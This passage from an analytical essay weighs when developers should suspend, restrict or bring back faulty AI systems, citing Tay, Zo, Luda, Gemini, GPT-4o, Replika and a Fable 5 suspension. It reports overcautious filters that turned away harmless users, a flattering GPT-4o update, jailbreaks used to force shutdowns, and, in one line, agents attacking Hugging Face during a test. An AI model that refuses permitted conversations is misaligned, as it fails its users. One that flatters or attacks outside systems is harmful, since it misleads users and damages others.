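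A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming" and a relaunch within weeks, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Pichai also wrote that the company would keep working "for however long it takes". The relaunch took six months. The delay is to Google's credit if the feature was not ready, because a developer that keeps to a promised date may stop testing too early. But Google would have done better to give no timeline until it knew how long the repair would take.

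On 28 August Google announced that images of people would return over the coming days. It had replaced the model behind the feature, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3, which was one way to improve the feature as Raghavan had promised. By a strict standard this was no longer the system Google had paused, but that hardly matters, because users do not care which model makes their pictures.

Google said much less about whether it had fixed the fault. Dave Citron, a senior director of product management, listed technical improvements, "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises, and clear product principles", in a statement quoted by Quartz. He also claimed "significant progress in providing a better user experience". Google added in *New in Gemini* that Imagen 3 compared well with other image generators on a wide range of benchmarks. A generator can do well on such general benchmarks and still draw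 the wrong people in a historical scene.

Google could have directly measured the two problems in Raghavan's account, misplaced diversity and needless refusals. A suitable test would include several hundred requests each for historical scenes, people in everyday situations, and a particular kind of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". Google could then have published how often the old and new versions got each kind of request wrong. The test would need all three kinds because a developer can eliminate misplaced diversity by making everybody look alike or by refusing anything historical.

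In Google's defence, anyone with access could check the results for themselves by asking for a picture of America's founders. At first, though, only paying subscribers could make images of people, and only in English. Everyone could make images without people in them, according to Landi (2024), in *Google updates AI image generation tools following inaccuracy incident*. Google said it would use subscribers' feedback before giving more users access.

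The company also ruled out some images, including photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of a child. Both rules prevent serious abuse, but the ban on depicting children also prevents a teacher from making a picture of pupils in a Roman classroom.

### What has to stay the same

Whether a system counts as having been brought back depends on what people wanted from its return as well as on the technology. Gemini's users wanted to generate images of people, so any new model that could do this satisfied them. Some of Luda's users wanted a particular character, while hardly anyone was waiting for Tay to return.

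A condition for re-releasing a product should apply to any later product that shares the cause of the original's failure, because a new name makes no difference to the people the original harmed. So Lee's condition for Tay also applied to Zo. The two bots shared at least some technology, Microsoft had never fully explained what went wrong with Tay, and it was again offering young people a chatbot that might insult them. Microsoft should have explained publicly how Zo avoided Tay's faults.

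The same rule gives a mixed result for Luda. The new bot no longer picked sentences from a store of other people's messages, so that cause was gone. But some men had manipulated the first Luda into sexual conversations, probably attracted in part by its persona of a friendly 20-year-old woman, and Scatter Lab kept that persona. It therefore added penalties for people who sent abusive messages and software to detect those messages. This persona would have required both however good the new model was.

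Such a rule would require only a short public explanation from a company that has probably done the analysis already, though companies might object to answering for an old failure at every launch. The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows what caused the failure, as with the replies that users had not dictated to Tay. The developer should then assume that a similar product has the same fault until tests suggest otherwise.

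A product can also differ so much from its predecessor that the old condition barely applies. In 2024 Scatter Lab launched Zeta, an app on which users, most of them apparently under 20, role-play with characters such as gang bosses and school bullies. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that users spend an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on it, and that a tester easily steered one character into an erotic exchange. The company's lawyer told Moon that after Luda "we could not afford another mistake" and that it had built new ways of making data anonymous. Those precautions are useful against Luda's privacy problem, but they don't address the risks to teenagers who spend hours role-playing with Zeta's characters.

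One advantage of keeping the old name is that the public knows what to test. People sometimes know this even when the name changes. Bloomberg's reporter sent Zo a video clip of Hitler to see whether it would react as Tay had, and Zo replied that it could not read that type of file yet.

### Repairs that block harmless use

The easiest way to stop a chatbot from saying something terrible about a subject is to stop it discussing the subject at all, but the bot can then rebuff users who mention the subject harmlessly, as Zo did. A Quartz writer who checked in on Zo for over a year told it "I get bullied sometimes", and it offered sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer sent "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or told the writer to stop talking politics.

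This simple experiment was a good one because the two messages differ only in the words "for being Muslim". Zo also brushed off a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", but replied cheerfully when the writer mentioned going to church on Sunday. If the user kept raising a blocked subject, the bot left the conversation, in one case saying "like im better than u bye".

Microsoft declined to tell Quartz why "bar mitzvah" had this effect. Zo's filter probably reacted to words associated with religion or ethnicity regardless of the rest of the message. Such a filter is easy to build, while telling a friendly remark about Jewish people from a hostile one can be hard even for a person. But a word filter mostly restricts the people whose lives involve those words. Because of the repair Microsoft made after Tay praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust, a Jewish teenager could not tell Zo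 about a bar mitzvah.

The filter also failed to block Zo's remark about the Quran. Zo was responding to a question about healthcare, which contained no religious words, so a filter that checked only users' messages would have let it through. Zo therefore refused harmless conversations about Islam but could still insult the religion when asked about something else.

Google has had the same difficulty with images. In 2015 its image-recognition software labelled some Black people as gorillas. Quartz notes that the company blocked the label, along with "monkey" and "chimp", instead of training the software on more varied photographs. This prevented the insulting mistake but also left the software unable to label actual gorillas. Gemini's faults in 2024 also came partly from precautions, as Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators.

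Scatter Lab's method is gentler. When its software flags a message as sexual, aggressive or prejudiced, Luda either avoids the subject or gives a scripted reply, such as "Isn't that a prejudice?" to an attack on minorities. This keeps the conversation going and responds to what the user seems to mean. But someone who repeated an insult they had received at school, hoping for sympathy, might be wrongly accused of prejudice. Such errors are more serious because abusive users face penalties.

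Developers tend to accept these drawbacks because they hardly notice them. An offensive reply produces a screenshot and perhaps a headline, while a user whom the bot refuses to answer usually just stops talking to it. A company that recently had to suspend a product has even more reason to worry about the headline. Anthropic made this kind of repair to Fable 5 when it added a classifier that also blocks some ordinary coding requests.

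The usual measures of safety also leave out how often a chatbot turns away harmless messages. A chatbot that answered every message with "let's talk about something else" would give 100% safe replies. Luda's 99.56% has the same problem, because an evasive answer to a harmless question would presumably count as safe. A developer that publishes its system's share of unsafe replies should also publish how often the system turns away harmless messages. Pairs of messages like the two that Quartz's writer sent would be a good way to measure this, since they also show which groups of users the system turns away.

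Blocking a whole subject can still be reasonable for a few weeks, while engineers work on something more precise. Lauren Kunze, who runs the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz about one such alternative. The company's bots can remember details within a conversation, but a person has to approve anything they learn before they use it with other people. Kunze said that trolls from 4chan had repeatedly tried and failed to corrupt one of the bots. This method protects only against users who teach a bot bad things, but it doesn't stop anyone from mentioning a religion.

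Microsoft still had Zo's blocks in place in July 2018, some 19 months after the launch. After Quartz asked about them that month, Zo began trying to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, and left the conversation only if that failed. It still refused to talk about being Muslim, and Microsoft would not say whether that would change.

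## Suspending a system that many people depend on

Microsoft could leave Tay offline for more than eight months and then release a different chatbot because almost nobody had needed Tay. Five features made it cheap to stop, and many later systems lack most of them:

- Tay was free entertainment. Someone who uses a chatbot to write software, or for company during an illness, loses much more than a source of jokes when it disappears.
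- It was a day old, so nobody had formed habits around it. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.
- Microsoft alone ran it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or somebody leaks them, the developer cannot shut down what other people build with them, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. Control of an AI agent may also be divided among several companies. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, warns that stopping such an agent in one place may leave it running in another.
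- No customer had built software on it. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, GitHub (2026) had to withdraw the model from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day, and apologised to its own users for the disruption.
- Its faults were in plain view. Anyone could read Tay's tweets, so Microsoft learned of the problem within hours and had little need to explain why the bot had gone. A chatbot that talks to people privately can do harm for weeks before anyone notices a pattern. If the developer then suspends it, most users will have seen nothing wrong.

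### How the number of users affects the decision

By the rule derived earlier, a developer should suspend a system when (1 − *r*)*h* > *c*, where *h* is the hourly harm, *r* is the share of it that a restriction would remove, and *c* is the users' extra hourly loss from suspension. Suppose that *N* people use the system, that it does each of them *a* units of harm an hour, and that each would lose *b* units an hour without it. The developer should then suspend it when

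(1 − *r*)*Na* > *Nb*.

The total harm a chatbot does and the total good it does both grow in proportion to its number of users. Suspending a chatbot with a billion users is therefore no harder to justify than suspending one with a thousand, as long as each does the same harm and the same good per user. A large user base is not in itself a reason to keep a faulty system running.

The number of users does matter when harm and loss grow at different rates, most clearly when the harm falls on people who don't use the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak lets one group of criminals do a million units of damage an hour to hospitals, and that each legitimate user would lose 10 units an hour from a suspension. With 10,000 users, the total loss would be 100,000 units an hour, so the developer should suspend the system. With a million users, it would be 10 million, and under the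 formula the developer should leave the system on. That result is uncomfortable because the patients never agreed to run a risk for the convenience of programmers. A developer might reasonably give extra weight to harm to outsiders.

Losing a service is also worse for each user when many others lose it at the same time, because competitors may not have room for them all. If competitors can take 100 million more people, nearly all users of a service with 50 million people can find a substitute during a suspension. If the service has 1.2 billion users, at most one in twelve can. The loss per user, *b*, then rises with the number of users, *N*.

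Dependence adds a loss that the original formula leaves out, which is the damage done at the moment of switching off, however short the suspension. Jobs fail halfway, engineers spend the night moving to another model, and some people are distressed. Call this one-off loss *K*. Over a suspension of *T* hours, the developer should suspend only when

(1 − *r*)*h* > *c* + *K*/*T*.

If a restricted system would still do 40 units of harm an hour, *c* is 10 and *K* is 900, the suspension has to last more than 30 hours to do more good than harm. For Tay, *K* was close to zero, so a precautionary pause of a few hours would have been well worth it. For a system that people depend on, a short pause can be the worst choice, because it causes the whole one-off loss but prevents only a few hours of harm.

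A rare fault can still affect many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A fault that affects one user in a million each week would affect 1,200 of them, and a week-long trial with 10,000 users would have a 99% chance of missing it.

Whether 1,200 victims a week justify a suspension depends on how badly they are harmed. If society would spend $10 million to prevent one death, a fault that killed all 1,200 would do $12 billion of harm a week, or $10 for each of the system's 1.2 billion users. The developer should then suspend the system unless the average user would lose more than $10 from a week without it. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in August 2025, according to VentureBeat, which is less than $5 a week, although the service may be worth more to people than they pay for it. If the fault instead spoiled each victim's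 evening, and each spoiled evening counted as $50 of harm, the total would be $60,000 a week, far too little to justify suspending the system.

Having more users strengthens the case for preparing a fallback. One that costs $12 million to build costs one cent per user in a service with 1.2 billion users, and $12,000 per user in a service with a thousand.

### GPT-4o's removal and retirement

All of this depends on how much people lose, and OpenAI learned something about this by accident. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows the industry, wrote that there was "no deprecation period at all". Old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

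Users protested within hours. Sam Altman soon promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and by 12 August it appeared in all of their menus by default. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. OpenAI had reversed the retirement, though only for paying subscribers, whereas Tay's suspension became permanent.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from that week. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said its removal without notice was a huge blow. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

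Lai also linked users' reactions to the way OpenAI removed the model. Of the posts that used strongly coercive words, such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the posts that mentioned loss of choice mildly or not at all. Only 31 posts used strongly coercive words, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, whose owners had all chosen to post under a protest hashtag. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt, but it cannot show how common they were among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI also had not presented the change as a response to danger, and users may accept a model's removal more readily if they hear that it has been hurting people.

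OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced the date 15 days earlier, on 29 January, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate demand, since people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. As Wu notes, OpenAI had also begun switching some emotional conversations to other models, whichever one the user had selected. Fifteen days is not obviously "plenty of notice", and OpenAI later gave users of its o3 model 90 days, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026).

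OpenAI set a separate timetable for developers who had built on GPT-4o. On 17 February it removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the developer version that was updated to match the model in ChatGPT. A fixed version from November 2024 was still available when Wu wrote, but it lacked the later changes that some users had liked.

GPT-4o also shows that dependence can be a reason both to withdraw a model and to keep it running. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. If a model's fault is that people come to rely on it too much, the people it harms most are also likely to suffer most when the developer takes it away. The developer can reduce the harm of withdrawal, for instance by phasing the model out gradually, but a slower withdrawal also prolongs the harm from overreliance.

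### Replika in February 2023

The best measurements of this kind of loss come from Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February restore the old version.

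*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from an average of about 23 to 141 per day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%), and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

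These figures show a sharp reaction, but they are an imperfect measure of harm. A program counted the mental health posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone". The researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems and found that 34 explicitly described struggling with one. Of those 34, 32 blamed the changes to Replika. People who post on a fan forum are also likely to be more attached to the product than the average user.

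In another study, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 320 users of companion apps and asked them to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
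|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter, but mourning stayed well above the level for an unchanged companion. But people whose companion had not changed expected to mourn more when they could go back. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden change. Since the participants only imagined the loss, the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

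*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes research in which users recreated lost companions on other platforms or on their own computers, then questioned whether the result was the same companion. Similarly, Lai reports that when the Soulmate app shut down, users who saw their companion as portable tried to rebuild it, while others grieved as if it had died. Whether a substitute exists therefore depends partly on what the user thinks they have lost.

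### What business customers lost in June 2026

Businesses that lost Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 had no notice and could not buy an exemption. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that access returned 19 days later on different terms. After 7 July, subscribers could use the model only if they bought usage credits.

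The damage was probably modest. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for corporate customers, judged that most companies had not yet built anything important on a three-day-old model. It warned that the next suspension might come longer after a model's release.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured the effect on programmers by following 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and comparing them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable. Hua counted the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were merged within seven days. After adjusting for differences between developers and between days, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data are consistent with no effect, and a large effect is unlikely.

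Most of these developers switched models. Fable had accounted for 82% of their pull requests before the suspension. During it, Opus 4.8 accounted for 75%, although it scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. In the two weeks after Fable's return, its share recovered to only 27%. Developers may have found the older model good enough, or they may not have wanted to pay for credits.

A serious weakness of the measure is that these developers already got about 93% of their pull requests accepted before Fable existed. In a sample Hua checked, the developers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves. Someone who approves nearly all of their own work will have much the same success rate with a worse model, even if the work takes longer or they avoid the hardest tasks. Still, *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a similar result from a study of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which found that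 losing the chatbot had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output in the short run.

The studies suggest that a good substitute matters more than the number of people affected. Programmers could still get working code from a slightly weaker model, but a model that OpenAI called its most advanced could not replace Rui for Rui's user. Neither result is strong evidence of how a suspension would affect a hospital or bank that has used one model for years and no longer has staff who can do the work without it.

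### Shutdowns provoked by attackers or rivals

If a developer or government required a shutdown for any demonstrated fault, anyone who could demonstrate one could take the service away from everybody else. An extortionist could threaten to publish a jailbreak just before a product launch, and a competitor could pay researchers to look for one. They would usually succeed, because every current model has some weakness of this kind. Forrester wrote of Fable 5 that a model's availability now depends on who knows how to get past its safeguards.

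Nobody has shown that anyone did this to Fable. Amazon, whose report led to the order, had reasons to want the model online, since it was Anthropic's largest backer and sold access to Fable through its cloud service. But rivals can benefit from a shutdown they didn't cause. The State of AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax promptly advertised its own model as one that nobody could switch off centrally.

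The objection defeats a rule that suspends a system for any demonstrated fault, but not one that suspends it only for serious faults. Under a severity threshold, an attacker would have to find something dangerous, and a developer should want to know about that whoever reports it. A rival's report may be true even if it is self-serving. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could help set the threshold.

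Even with a threshold, some reports will look serious but turn out not to be. One solution is a short pause that ends automatically unless outside assessors confirm the danger. This limits how long a false alarm can keep a service offline, but 20 false alarms a year, at two days each, would still keep it offline for 40 days. Users would also suffer the full one-off loss with each pause. If many people depend on a system, somebody should therefore try to reproduce the fault before the developer switches anything off, unless the possible harm is so great that even a few hours matter.

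### Is dependence the developer's own fault?

A critic might reply that a developer who cannot reasonably suspend a system has chosen to build it that way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this among its design constraints for deploying AI safely: a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a rollback or an emergency shutdown. If it has created one, the paper requires the system to stop all safety-relevant work until somebody restores the ability to shut it down.

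Developers have a lot of influence over how much people depend on a system. They decide whether to keep an older model running, how many products to build on one system, and whether to give a chatbot a personality that invites attachment. They also write the contracts, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these warn customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, so that customers plan for it.

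But users and customers also create dependence, sometimes in ways the developer cannot see. OpenAI, for example, did not decide that somebody would build a business around GPT-4o's quirks. More importantly, the people who lose the service, such as patients whose clinic relies on the software, are mostly not the people who failed to prepare. Blaming the developer does not reduce *c* or help those patients.

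If users' dependence always counted in favour of keeping a system online, though, a developer could protect itself from suspension by making people as dependent as possible. Whoever decides on a suspension should still count users' losses in full, regardless of who caused the dependence. Regulators or customers should separately hold the developer responsible for having no fallback, ideally by checking for one before the system has many users.

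### Which preparations work

Restricting a single feature is the mildest option, and it works when the fault is confined to that feature and people use the product for something else. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people for six months while the rest of the app kept running. Replika's maker also removed only one feature, but it was the reason many subscribers paid. A developer should find out which features its users depend on most before assuming that a partial restriction will be mild.

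Rollback has a good record of restoring service. OpenAI reversed its flattering update to GPT-4o in about a day in April 2025, and when it withdrew the model that August, it brought it back within days. The evidence that rollback also relieves distress is much weaker, because it comes mainly from De Freitas and colleagues' imagined scenario.

The strongest evidence is for a fallback, at least in programming. Hua's developers moved to Opus 4.8 and apparently got about as much accepted as before. GitHub's users also had a fallback on 16 July 2026, when a fault at GitHub's supplier caused errors in Fable 5 for four and a half hours. About 31% of requests failed at the worst point, but users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose one, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

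However, a fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found, according to Amazon's report. If that ability was too dangerous to leave online, sending everyone to Opus did not remove the danger, and if it was harmless, there was little reason to suspend Fable.

Some companies plan to fall back on people instead. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on keeping businesses running when AI fails, argues that this works only if the company still employs enough people who can do the work manually, and they practise often enough to keep the skill.

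Advance notice helps people prepare for a model's retirement, but a developer can seldom give it before an emergency suspension. *Beyond Training* found that Amazon's cloud service notifies customers and helps them migrate before it withdraws a model, and that OpenAI emails its customers and publishes the retirement date. Nobody seems to have compared users who got two weeks' notice with users who got 90 days, so it is unknown how much is enough. Fifteen days' notice did not end the campaign for GPT-4o, as Wu was still collecting posts from it in March 2026. Giving notice also keeps a faulty system online for longer, so it is better suited to old models than to dangerous ones.

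Naming a person with authority to stop the system would fill a gap Perez found in existing practice. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept in the analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and social harm usually lacked a legal or institutional element, such as the authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents usually lacked the technical means. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents Perez examined contained a binding duty to be able to stop a system.

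This suggests that people often lack the authority to suspend a system, but giving it to them may not be enough. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. When everyone may stop a machine, each person can leave it to somebody else, which is a good argument for assigning the job to one named person and a deputy. That person must still recognise the emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff received a warning about the company's agents before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but let the test continue.

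Rehearsal might help with that, but it has the least direct evidence of the six measures. Forrester and *The AI Resilience Gap* both recommend testing fallbacks before anyone needs them, which is sensible advice rather than a finding. A developer could gather evidence by asking for volunteers, withdrawing the model from a random half of them for a day, and comparing how much work each half finished and how many in each went to a competitor. This would train the staff who have to switch the system off, reveal customers whose fallback does not work, and let the developer estimate *c* instead of guessing it. It would not measure what happens when everyone loses the service at once, because the volunteers could still turn to colleagues who had it.
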